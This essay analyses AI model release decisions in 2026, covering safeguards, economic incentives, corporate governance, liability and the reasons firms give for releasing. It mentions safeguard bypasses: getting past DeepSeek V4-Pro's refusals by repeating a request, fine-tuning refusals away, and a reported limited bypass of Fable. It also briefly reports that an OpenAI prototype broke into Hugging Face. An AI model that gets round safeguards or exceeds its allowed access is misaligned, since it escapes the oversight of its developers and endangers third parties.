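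Anthropic has tried to reach more defenders by giving them the model's results without letting them instruct it. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Enterprise customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit, and a person has to approve each patch. A suggested patch still reveals where a flaw is, so the approach is safer for private code than for open-source code, which an attacker could submit as easily as its maintainer could. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

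OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its models with hacking skills only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios. It was already vetting applicants in June, when Anthropic had no date for a formal programme covering Mythos. A defender or attacker whom one company refuses can now try the other, so the stricter company's vetting achieves little if the other company's vetting is lax and its model is just as capable.

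### Safeguards for open weights

An open model's weights come with only the safeguards built in during training. In most open models, the only such safeguard is a learned refusal of harmful requests. Users can remove it with further training or, with DeepSeek V4-Pro, get past it by repeating the request.

A developer can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that someone who removes the model's refusals still can't get that knowledge from it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered out material relevant to biological weapons, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining data, and then tried to teach the models the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this retraining, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. The filtering did not noticeably reduce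 the models' other abilities.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. They were also far smaller than frontier models, which might infer some of the missing facts, and a state could do much more retraining than the researchers tried. Filtering is less promising for hacking, which requires much the same skills as repairing software. Careful filtering could give a developer a reasonable case for publishing a model with modest biological skills, but it gives little support for publishing the weights of a Mythos-class model.

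### A danger in April, a product in June

Critics see the launch of Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, as a reversal because about two months earlier Anthropic had described models of that class as too dangerous for general sale. In early June, CyberScoop was still reporting that the company would not release such models to the public because it lacked sufficient safeguards. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares on the stock market.

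Anthropic replies that the safeguards had changed. Dianne Penn, a head of product management there, attributed the timing to "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Anthropic had already made a public release conditional on better safeguards in its April announcement, and in the month before the launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. The product it sold in June also refused many requests that Mythos Preview would fulfil.

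The charge of simple contradiction therefore fails. The April warning was also more than marketing. Willison (2026) remarked in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement about it, but he judged the caution justified in this case. The flaws that developers have since confirmed and fixed support that judgement.

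The timing is harder to assess. Anthropic wrote that it had prioritized releasing Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Blocking most of biology made the product less useful to paying customers, which suggests the company took the danger seriously. But because it had set no pass mark in April, outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards met a standard or the company settled for what it had by June.

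The same problem arose again in November. Teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on a biological task, and graders estimated that their results would have taken 15 working days without the model. The estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that this did not call for a higher risk rating, but asked what number would have called for one.

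An experiment could test Anthropic's reply. If Fable's safeguards work, an attacker should get no more help from Fable than from Opus 4.8, which was already on public sale. Researchers could give Fable to one skilled team and only Opus to another, let both try to get around the safeguards, and compare how far each got into a test network in a month. If the Fable team did no better, Anthropic would have removed the danger it described in April. The critics would be right about the product if the Fable team did much better, even if nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

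Outside testers rarely get that much time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that they often have only days to test a model, can usually see only its answers, and often cannot verify what the developer tells them. The UK institute and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues suggest that testers may need full access to a model's internal workings, under strict security, when the model is a large advance and the decision to release it depends on their results. Such access would also create a risk, because a tester who knew exactly how the classifiers failed could leak the details.

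Anthropic's internal records would also help, because they could show how many partial bypasses testers found before release and whether the company would have postponed the launch if the UK institute had completed a universal bypass. Later records could show how long real bypasses worked before the company noticed them. Imperfect classifiers may be good enough if Anthropic closes a bypass within hours, but not if attackers can use one for weeks.

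## Do companies undervalue catastrophic risk when they decide to release?

Anthropic set no public pass mark for Fable 5's safeguards, so it decided for itself that they were good enough. Economic theory predicts that a company in that position will lean towards release, because it collects the revenue but bears only part of the losses from any catastrophe. The size of the bias depends on the share of the losses the company bears (*χ* in Commey's formula) and on whether anything else compensates for the rest.

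### What a company can lose

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose their investment but do not have to pay the company's debts. A company that causes more damage than it can pay for goes bankrupt, and its victims are not compensated for the rest. In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem, because a court cannot collect money that a defendant does not have. He showed that such a defendant takes too many risks and spends too little on preventing accidents. It also has little reason to buy insurance against losses that would mostly fall on other people.

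Suppose a release would earn a company $5 billion and carries a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The company is worth $1.75 trillion, roughly Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading in November 2026. Society's expected loss from the damage is $10 billion, but the company's is only $1.75 billion because it cannot lose more than it is worth. The company's share of the expected loss, *χ*, is therefore 17.5%. If users also get $4 billion of benefit beyond the price they pay, releasing the model gains the company $3.25 billion on average, while society loses $1 billion.

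The same gap can lead a company to spend too little on safeguards. A safeguard that costs $1.5 billion and halves the chance of the catastrophe would save society an expected $5 billion but the company only $875 million, so the company would not buy it. A safeguard that halved the damage to $5 trillion would save the company nothing, since $5 trillion would still bankrupt it.

The problem is worse with small companies. A start-up worth $2 billion that publishes an equally dangerous model expects to lose only $2 million. Even the large company's $1.75 billion figure is right only if investigators trace the catastrophe to its model and a court holds it responsible for what a criminal did with it.

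Victims would also recover much less than shareholders lost. Most of the $1.75 trillion reflects expected future profits, which would disappear after a catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share sale. That would cover about 1.3% of $10 trillion in damage, and victims would compete for it with computing suppliers, to whom Anthropic had committed roughly $800 billion.

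### Benefits the company cannot charge for

A company also leaves out some of the benefits of a release. If users got $10 billion of benefit beyond the price, instead of $4 billion, society would gain from the release, but a company that had to pay for all the harm would decide against it.

| Expected result of releasing | Users gain $4 billion | Users gain $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Society | Loses $1 billion | Gains $5 billion |
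| Company that can lose only its own value | Gains $3.25 billion | Gains $3.25 billion |
| Company that pays for all the harm | Loses $5 billion | Loses $5 billion |

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations since 1948. At that rate, a release that earned $5 billion would be worth about $227 billion to society, far more than the $10 billion of expected harm.

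That figure is too generous for most model releases. Nordhaus measured the long-run value of new technology, including what people gained once competitors had copied it and prices had fallen. A single release adds much less if a rival will sell a similar model next month, because users would lose only a month of use if the release were withheld. Anyone who discounts a release's harm because substitutes are coming should discount its benefits for the same reason. Still, a hospital that avoids an attack because a software supplier used Fable to fix a flaw pays Anthropic nothing, so the company has too little reason to count that benefit.

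### Races and lone optimists

A company that weighed every harm its model could cause might still release too early if it expected a less careful rival to overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between teams building AI. Each team chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1, and its speed is its ability minus that level. The fastest team wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals its level of precaution.

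With two teams that know each other's abilities, the leader can afford a level of precaution of

*Δ* ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1,

where *Δ* is its lead and *e* is enmity. Enmity is 0 if a team would be equally happy for its rival to succeed, and 1 if it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would do better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. With a lead of 0.2, the winner's AI is safe only 20% of the time if enmity is 1, and 50% of the time if it is 0.4. The model also implies that more teams, and more information about rivals' abilities, tend to make the race more dangerous.

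In the model, one winner takes everything, which overstates the pressure to launch an ordinary product. A company that launches three months late loses customers but can win some back. The model fits better if companies believe that whoever first automates AI research will stay ahead. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as claiming in its listing documents that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research.

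Companies can also release too much without being greedy or rushed. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. When several people can each take an action alone, whoever most overestimates its value decides whether it happens. Suppose five companies each consider publishing the weights of a model that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If release required three of the five to agree, the chance would be less than 1%.

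These figures assume that the companies err independently. Companies that rely on the same tests will often make the same mistake, which brings the 41% closer to 10% but makes a majority vote less protective. Having many deciders also helps when a release would do good, because one overcautious company cannot stop it. The curse matters most for open weights, because a single mistaken publication is enough to make them available and nobody can reverse it.

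Companies could reduce both problems by agreeing to wait for one another, but such an agreement may break competition law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that American regulators might treat a joint pause as an illegal restriction of output, and that this risk alone may deter companies from cooperating. He suggests legal protection for safety agreements. Legislators would have to keep this protection narrow, because companies could also use a promise to delay dangerous products to keep prices high.

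### Customers, investors and insurers

A company can lose business over a failure before a court orders it to pay anything. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warns that failures by AI agents could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs and a loss of trust among business customers. These risks give Anthropic a strong reason to prevent failures that its customers would notice, but much less reason to protect a hospital that is not a customer and may never learn which model its attackers used.

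Caution can also put off customers. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data-retention rule among the company's difficulties, and Anthropic relaxed the rule after customers complained.

Investors bought more than $81 billion of Anthropic's shares despite several warnings about the company's risks. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also admitted that its models' abilities might improve faster than its safety measures, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety published a statement highlighting the company's risk-taking.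 The statement has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, according to the centre's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

This does not show that they ignored the warnings. A 0.1% chance of losing everything should lower a share price by about 0.1%, too little to notice among a day's ordinary price changes. A risk of human extinction should hardly affect the price, because investors who bought other shares instead would die too. The stock market is therefore a poor check on the worst outcomes, even if investors are rational.

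Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but not the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so the omission is weak evidence about how the company makes decisions. Still, the most detailed public account of Anthropic's risks covers losses to shareholders, which are $1.75 billion in the example, and mostly leaves out the other $8.25 billion, which falls on everyone else.

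Insurers would care about the larger loss if they had promised to pay for it. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Insurers can make a company more careful about losses of a few billion dollars, but not about losses they would never cover.

### Who inside a company can stop a release

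Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so a patient whose hospital loses its records in an attack cannot.

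Both companies have also given some power to people who are supposed to put the mission first. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the two arrangements.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian of the mission | A trust of up to five people with no financial stake | A non-profit foundation that owns 26% of the company |
| Who chooses the directors | The trust chooses four of seven; the founders control the vote on the rest | The foundation appoints and can remove all of them |
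| Who decides on a release | Unclear from the prospectus | The chief executive or a delegate, but the foundation's safety committee can halt it |
| Main weakness | The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz | Many foundation directors also sit on the company's board |

OpenAI's committee has the clearer power, because it can stop a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which reduces the conflict of interest. But Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that directors who serve on both boards would find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". She added that outsiders can hardly judge how well such a company is governed, because it has to publish so little.

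The best-known use of such a power came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, so it did not test whether a board could block a dangerous model. It did show that legal authority over a company has little effect if staff and investors refuse to accept its use, and both groups usually profit when the company sells more.

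The original design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust let a large enough majority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Fortune (2026) reported on researchers who consider Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, and identified this override as the key difference. The override reassures investors, but it weakens the trust when protecting outsiders would cost shareholders most.

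Kevin Frazier, another law professor, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's system was "a gamble of sorts on the character" of its trustees. It is also a gamble on the character of its founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters. This majority protects them from investors who want faster releases, but nobody outside the company can remove them if they become too willing to take risks.

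### When restriction pays

Restricting access to a model can be profitable too. Commey points out that controlled access protects a company's subscription revenue, gives it data on how people use the model and makes customers dependent on the company. The company keeps these advantages even if the restriction protects nobody. It may therefore restrict access more than society would want, especially since it does not bear the loss of what excluded defenders could have achieved.

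Fable's distillation safeguards show how hard it is to separate safety motives from commercial ones. The safeguards may slow the spread of dangerous abilities to less careful laboratories, and they protect Anthropic's lead over competitors. Anthropic's original plan to weaken Fable's help with frontier AI research without telling users could also have served both purposes.

Which release risks a company undervalues depends on how it makes money. A company that sells hosted access has little to gain from publishing its model's weights. One that earns its money elsewhere may publish them to undercut a competitor's product or make its own model the industry standard, while the harm from misuse falls on other people. Hosted providers are therefore more likely to launch a model too early than to publish weights they should have kept private. Their warnings about open models deserve some suspicion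 because those models compete with their products.

### Promises under competition

A company could show that it takes outsiders' losses seriously by promising in advance to forgo revenue if a model proves too dangerous. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes.

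Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026, the same day its staff got access to Mythos Preview. According to Semafor, one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed the lack of effective regulation. By July, Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times.

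According to the executive, the company gave up a precaution because it didn't expect rivals to match it, which is what the race model predicts. The shared date proves little, since rewriting such a policy takes longer than a day. Anthropic then kept Mythos Preview off general sale, even though it was no longer bound by a pledge to pause. This suggests the company gives some weight to harm to others, but outsiders now have to trust that it will do so again when waiting costs more.

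OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change. If several companies adopt such clauses, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have promised more without inventing new practices.

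All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. They used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how likely or how large a harm would have to be to fit those words. Without those numbers, nobody can repeat the calculation in the example above for a real release, or catch a company that raises its limit when a profitable model is ready. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors, who help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety in other dangerous industries.

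Stelling and colleagues graded what the documents promised rather than what staff did, and a company may be more careful than its policy requires, so low grades do not prove that the companies behave badly. The study also came out before Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) described a broader comparison from July 2026, in which the Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies and Anthropic led in five of six areas. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that the industry as a whole still failed on existential threats. The company that ranks first is more careful than its rivals, but that is a low standard if they are all under the same pressure.

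The evidence therefore supports a moderate version of the economic argument. At least one leading company has given up revenue for safety, but companies have weakened promises that would have required them to do so, and few outsiders have the power or information to object.

### Making companies pay

Requiring companies to publish their risks would be the cheapest remedy. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) studied public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that almost none acknowledged the danger of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety. The sample left out private companies, which then included Anthropic and OpenAI. Mandatory reporting can change behaviour. After British companies had to report their greenhouse gas emissions, they cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. But a company that reported a 0.1% chance of catastrophe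 would be guessing, because it can't measure that risk the way it measures its emissions each year.

The law already makes companies pay for some of the harm they cause. American courts can find a company negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, even if its whole industry is equally careless. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owners were held liable because it had no working radio, although few tugboats had one. They argue that voluntary AI safety standards could gain legal force in this way.

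A negligence rule can make even a judgment-proof company more careful. Suppose a court would consider the $1.5 billion safeguard reasonable care. The company would escape liability by buying it, saving $1.75 billion in expected losses, so it would now pay for the safeguard. But it would then owe nothing for the remaining $5 billion of expected harm and could release the model even if the benefits did not justify that harm.

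The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability for the most dangerous AI activities, which would make companies pay for harm even if they had been careful. He also wants courts to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In the example, the harm the company could not pay for has an expected value of $8.25 billion. If the same release had a 10% chance of causing a minor accident first, punitive damages of $82.5 billion for that accident would make the company count this harm when deciding whether to release, and a company worth $1.75 trillion could pay them.

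The proposal works only for dangers that give some warning, as hacking does but biological attacks may not. A court would have to estimate how close an accident came to disaster. American courts would probably reject a penalty of this size, because the Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's compensation. Strict liability would also do little about a foreign developer that publishes its weights and has no assets where the victims live.

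Governments could also require a company to insure itself before a release. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect its safeguards and charge careless companies more. Suppose the law required $100 billion of cover. If the 0.1% risk lasted a year, the start-up worth $2 billion would pay a premium of around $100 million, fifty times its expected loss without insurance. The company worth $1.75 trillion already stood to lose the first $100 billion, so insurance would add only the insurer's scrutiny and a reliable fund for victims. Compulsory insurance is therefore a better remedy for small, reckless developers than for the largest ones.

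Nuclear power has the best-known scheme of this kind. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American reactor owners to buy insurance and, since the 1970s, to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident at any plant. The insurance and the fund together provide roughly $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at about that amount. Kierans and colleagues note that the scheme ensures quick compensation but does not reduce the harm an accident can do. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion.

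A $16 billion liability cap for AI would make companies undervalue catastrophic risk even more. The company's expected liability would fall from $1.75 billion to $16 million, although it would still lose customers and investors after a catastrophe. Kierans and colleagues would offer a cap only to companies that a federal body had certified as following strict safety practices. The certifier would then have to provide most of the protection, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for reactors. The shared fund may be more useful to copy than the cap, because companies that had to pay for a competitor's disaster would have a reason to monitor that competitor's safeguards instead of racing to match its launch date.

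No level of liability would lead the company to make the right decision on both releases in the table. Its calculation is the same whether users gain $4 billion or $10 billion, so a rule strict enough to stop the harmful release would also stop the beneficial one. A government could pay companies for benefits they cannot charge for, such as repairs to open-source software, or it could give the decision to a regulator that counts users' gains as well as victims' losses.

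## Are the reasons companies give for releasing good ones?

A company that profits from a release may still be right to make it, so its reasons should be judged on their merits. AI companies and their supporters commonly give five: others will release the capability anyway, revenue keeps a careful company at the frontier, society learns by using the models, withholding them concentrates power, and the benefits are large.

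### Others will release it anyway

In April 2026 Anthropic predicted that hacking skills like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, perhaps beyond "actors who are committed to deploying them safely", and gave this as a reason to equip defenders first. The company uses a similar prediction to explain why it builds such models at all. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, calls building them "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to less careful developers. Neither statement on its own is a reason to sell a particular model to the public.

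For fifty years, philosophers have studied the excuse that someone else would do the same thing anyway. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover (1975) considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because someone equally able would otherwise take it. He noted that people defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way, and that the argument would also excuse a hired killer, since someone else will always do the job. Yet he found the argument hard for anyone who judges acts by their consequences to refute.

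Glover answered by looking at side effects. A scientist who refuses weapons work can do useful research instead, and refusing on principle may slightly discredit such work among colleagues. Glover admitted that these effects may be too weak to matter if the scientist is unknown and has a family to support, but a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. A frontier AI company is closer to Russell, because rivals, journalists and governments all notice when it withholds a model. *Making No Difference* (Pomona College, 2021) summarises another of Glover's worries, that if people generally accepted the excuse, they would use it to rationalise terrible behaviour in cases where their actions did make a difference.

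Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, uses the term "inconsequence argument" for the excuse that someone else would make the sale anyway. To use it, an arms seller would have to know that other suppliers could deliver the same products in the same quantity, at the same time and at no higher price. Buyers usually have some reason for choosing one seller over another, so Christensen argues that the seller should presume the sale makes a difference until the evidence shows otherwise. AI companies' own advertising strengthens that presumption. In June Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, and Fable 5 as leading on nearly every benchmark it had tested. If those descriptions were accurate, no other company was offering quite the same thing.

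Christensen also criticises British export licences that set no limit on quantity and left no record of value. A government that does not know how many weapons it has let a company sell cannot plausibly claim that the sales made no difference. A developer that publishes open weights has a similar problem because it cannot count the copies.

Once an equivalent AI model is on sale, the excuse that buyers would otherwise go to another supplier is stronger for AI than for advanced fighter aircraft. An attacker who loses access to one model may need only an account with another provider. According to the Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023), a country that loses access to American arms may need new training, spare parts and maintenance, and may struggle to keep its existing American equipment running. Advanced fighter aircraft are hard to replace, though rifles are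 not.

### Three firms that cite one another

Suppose firm A has a model with a dangerous skill and good safeguards, and could release it today. Firms B and C have weak safeguards and will have equivalent models ready in six and eight months, respectively. While only A's model is on sale, misuse causes $0.2 billion of expected harm a month. Once B or C is selling too, expected harm rises to $1 billion a month, because attackers use the service with the weakest safeguards. Suppose also that A's release brings both rivals' launches forward by two months, through distillation and competition.

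| What the firms do | When a weakly protected model goes on sale | Expected harm in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| All release as soon as they can | After 4 months | $8.8 billion |
| Only A withholds | After 6 months | $6 billion |
| Only B withholds | After 6 months | $7.2 billion |
| Only C withholds | After 4 months | $8.8 billion |
| All three withhold | Not that year | None |

A can truthfully say that $6 billion of the harm would have happened without its release, but the release adds the other $2.8 billion. Only $0.8 billion of that comes from misuse of A's own model. The remaining $2 billion comes from misuse of B's model during the extra two months it was available because A's release led B to launch earlier, and none of that misuse would appear in A's own records.

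By the same method, B's release adds $1.6 billion and C's adds nothing. The three contributions total $4.4 billion, half the harm the firms cause together. If each firm is responsible only for the difference it makes, no firm is responsible for the other half.

Philosophers disagree about that half. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, held that an act that makes no difference alone can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, withdrew the claim that we need to appeal to such sets when deciding how to act. He now thought that each person may act rightly, given what the others will do, even though they act wrongly together.

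In *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, Petersson (2018) distinguishes accomplices from people who would each have acted whatever the other did. Two people of the latter kind make no difference even as a pair, because without their joint action one of them would still have acted. Accomplices might not have gone ahead without each other. Firms that cite one another to justify a release resemble accomplices. If A, B and C would each wait as long as the other two did, all three could have waited.

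A firm that says it is releasing a model because its rivals will release theirs can test that reason by publicly offering to wait if they do, provided competition law allows it. If it would release even if all its rivals waited, their plans are not its reason for releasing. If the rivals refuse the offer, the firm has lost very little by making it.

C's contribution of zero also depends on B's safeguards already letting every attacker through. Suppose instead that each service has an independent 10% chance of containing a hole that a particular attacker can find. One service on sale gives the attacker a 10% chance of success, two give 19%, and three give 27%, so even the third seller adds eight percentage points.

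Some harms would be just as bad if any one contributor had held back. Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, imagine 51 people who shovel garden waste into a lake until it floods an island and drowns the man who lives there, although 50 would have been enough. A sceptic who argues that none of them did wrong has trouble explaining why it would seem fair to make the shovellers bear more of the cost of saving the man than an innocent bystander. By the same reasoning, AI companies could owe money towards protecting hospitals even if no single release made hospitals less safe.

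The argument that the harm would have happened anyway covers only harm that would have come at the same time, to the same people, through a model with safeguards no better than the company's. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. A company with a clear lead therefore can't use the argument for harm next month, though it can for harm next year, when other models would have caught up.

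### Revenue keeps a careful company at the frontier

According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, Anthropic's commercial strategy is based on the view that a laboratory that cares about safety has to compete at the frontier, because otherwise less careful laboratories will set it. On this view, being at the frontier also lets the laboratory hire the best safety researchers and publish safety practices that others may copy. This reasoning justifies a release only if sales pay for research, the research keeps the company near the frontier, and the company's influence reduces the danger by more than its competition adds.

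Of the reasons companies give, the claim that sales fund research is the best supported. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round, in 2021. According to Dubach, investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026, after its annualised revenue had grown from nothing to roughly $10 billion in three years. Few donors could pay for frontier research on that scale. But much of this income does not depend on dangerous capabilities. More than 95% of early Fable sessions never triggered a safeguard, so most customers seem to want help with ordinary work. The need for revenue is therefore a good reason to sell models with strong safeguards, but it does little to justify weakening them.

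OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's policy, which is some evidence that safety practices spread. Dubach cautions that large laboratories facing similar pressure from regulators may have developed them independently. Rivals do have a commercial reason to copy some precautions. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's safety work had helped it win large corporate customers because it also made the models more reliable and easier to control. Precautions that protect only third parties, such as Anthropic's pledge to pause, don't attract customers in this way, and Anthropic dropped that pledge, citing its competitors.

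A company's influence over the law could matter more than the example it sets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in the several years that Congress may take to act. If he is right, companies' own conduct will matter a great deal in the meantime, and legislators will need advice from people who understand the technology. In August he answered the charge that companies like his seek rules that would entrench them. He said Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors (Fortune, 2026). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. These exemptions are evidence in Anthropic's favour, although a rule can exempt start-ups and still benefit one frontier company more than another.

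The main objection is that the same revenue speeds up the race. Dubach observes that the faster Anthropic grows, the more its claim to improve safety depends on rivals copying its practices, because Anthropic itself is not slowing down. He also expects rivals to be less willing to copy a company that is taking their contracts. That may be too pessimistic, because companies often copy whatever wins customers, but it is plausible for costly precautions that customers never notice.

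A company can be more careful than its rivals and still make the world less safe. Suppose that without the company, a dangerous capability would arrive in four years with a 7% chance of disaster. By competing, the company brings the arrival forward to three years, and the lost year of preparation raises the risk to 10%. Its good example then makes the rest of the industry more careful, which lowers the risk to 8%, still one percentage point higher than if it had never competed. Nobody has measured either effect, so a real company could raise or lower the risk overall.

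This argument also conflicts with the claim that others will release anyway. The Stimson Center notes a similar conflict in American arms policy, where officials say both that buyers could easily go elsewhere and that sales give the United States influence over them. An AI company has little power to set standards if its product is easy to replace, and if it is far enough ahead to lead its industry, its releases make a real difference. A company can be partly replaceable and partly influential, but it cannot rely fully on both arguments for the same model.

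Every company can also think of itself as the careful one. Outsiders have more reason to believe a company that has given up revenue for safety, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos Preview off general sale, or that can name a costly precaution rivals adopted after it did. The revenue argument is reasonable for such a company if it sells with strong safeguards, but not for a company whose safety practices are no better than those of the rivals it would displace.

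### Society learns by using the models

Anthropic gave a version of this reason for keeping 30-day records of Fable's traffic. It expected the records to reveal "complex and novel attacks" and harmless requests that its classifiers had blocked.

Public use has revealed problems that testing missed, such as the disguised requests behind the 2025 espionage campaign and the limited bypass that outsiders reported within days of Fable's launch.

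A small group of vetted users would miss many problems that a public release would reveal. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million sessions. A trusted access programme with 100,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of encountering it, whereas a public service with 100 million sessions would encounter it about ten times. Vetted users are also mostly honest, so a company cannot learn from them how criminals will behave.

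But a company learns how criminals behave by letting them try to misuse its model. That can be worthwhile if each failure is small, someone notices it quickly and the company can fix it. For example, 20 unknown holes in a safeguard might each cause $5 million of damage before the company closed them. Many people would accept a total loss of $100 million in return for a much stronger safeguard. If one of the 20 instead helped someone start a pandemic, the company would learn about the hole too late to help the victims. Özcan and colleagues similarly warn that people may discover an open model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it.

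A company can reduce this drawback by practising on a less dangerous model, as Anthropic planned to do with Opus. But the lessons may not fully carry over, because a stronger model attracts stronger attackers. Anthropic expected that people who could make money from cyberattacks would work hard to get around Fable's safeguards.

Releasing a model's weights lets independent researchers learn from studying the model itself, which a hosted service does not allow. But the developer cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it, and that standard tests often fail to detect the change.

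Learning from how people use a model is a good reason for a hosted release when the likely failures are frauds, break-ins or annoying refusals, but it is a bad reason to let the model help users with pathogens, because the first serious failure could be irreversible.

### Withholding concentrates power

A company that does not sell its best model can still use it. Anthropic reported that the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to convert a program of 50 million lines in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. The trading firm IMC found that the model did well on nearly all its tests of trading analysis. A company that kept such a model to itself could use it to outcompete software firms and investors without one. Amodei told Fortune that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power. A government agency with sole use of a hacking model could search other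 countries' networks without the public knowing the capability existed.

Internal use also attracts less scrutiny. Customers, journalists and independent testers look for faults in a released model, but only the owner's staff see an internal one unless the owner gives others access. For example, the public learned about OpenAI's prototype because it broke into Hugging Face.

The reply is that selling hosted access leaves the company in control. It sets the price, decides which requests to refuse and can close any account. For example, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to include the model in most subscriptions for two weeks and then charge extra until it had more computing capacity. Customers can use the model, but they have no say over how it works or who gets the unrestricted version. Their payments may also make the company even more powerful.

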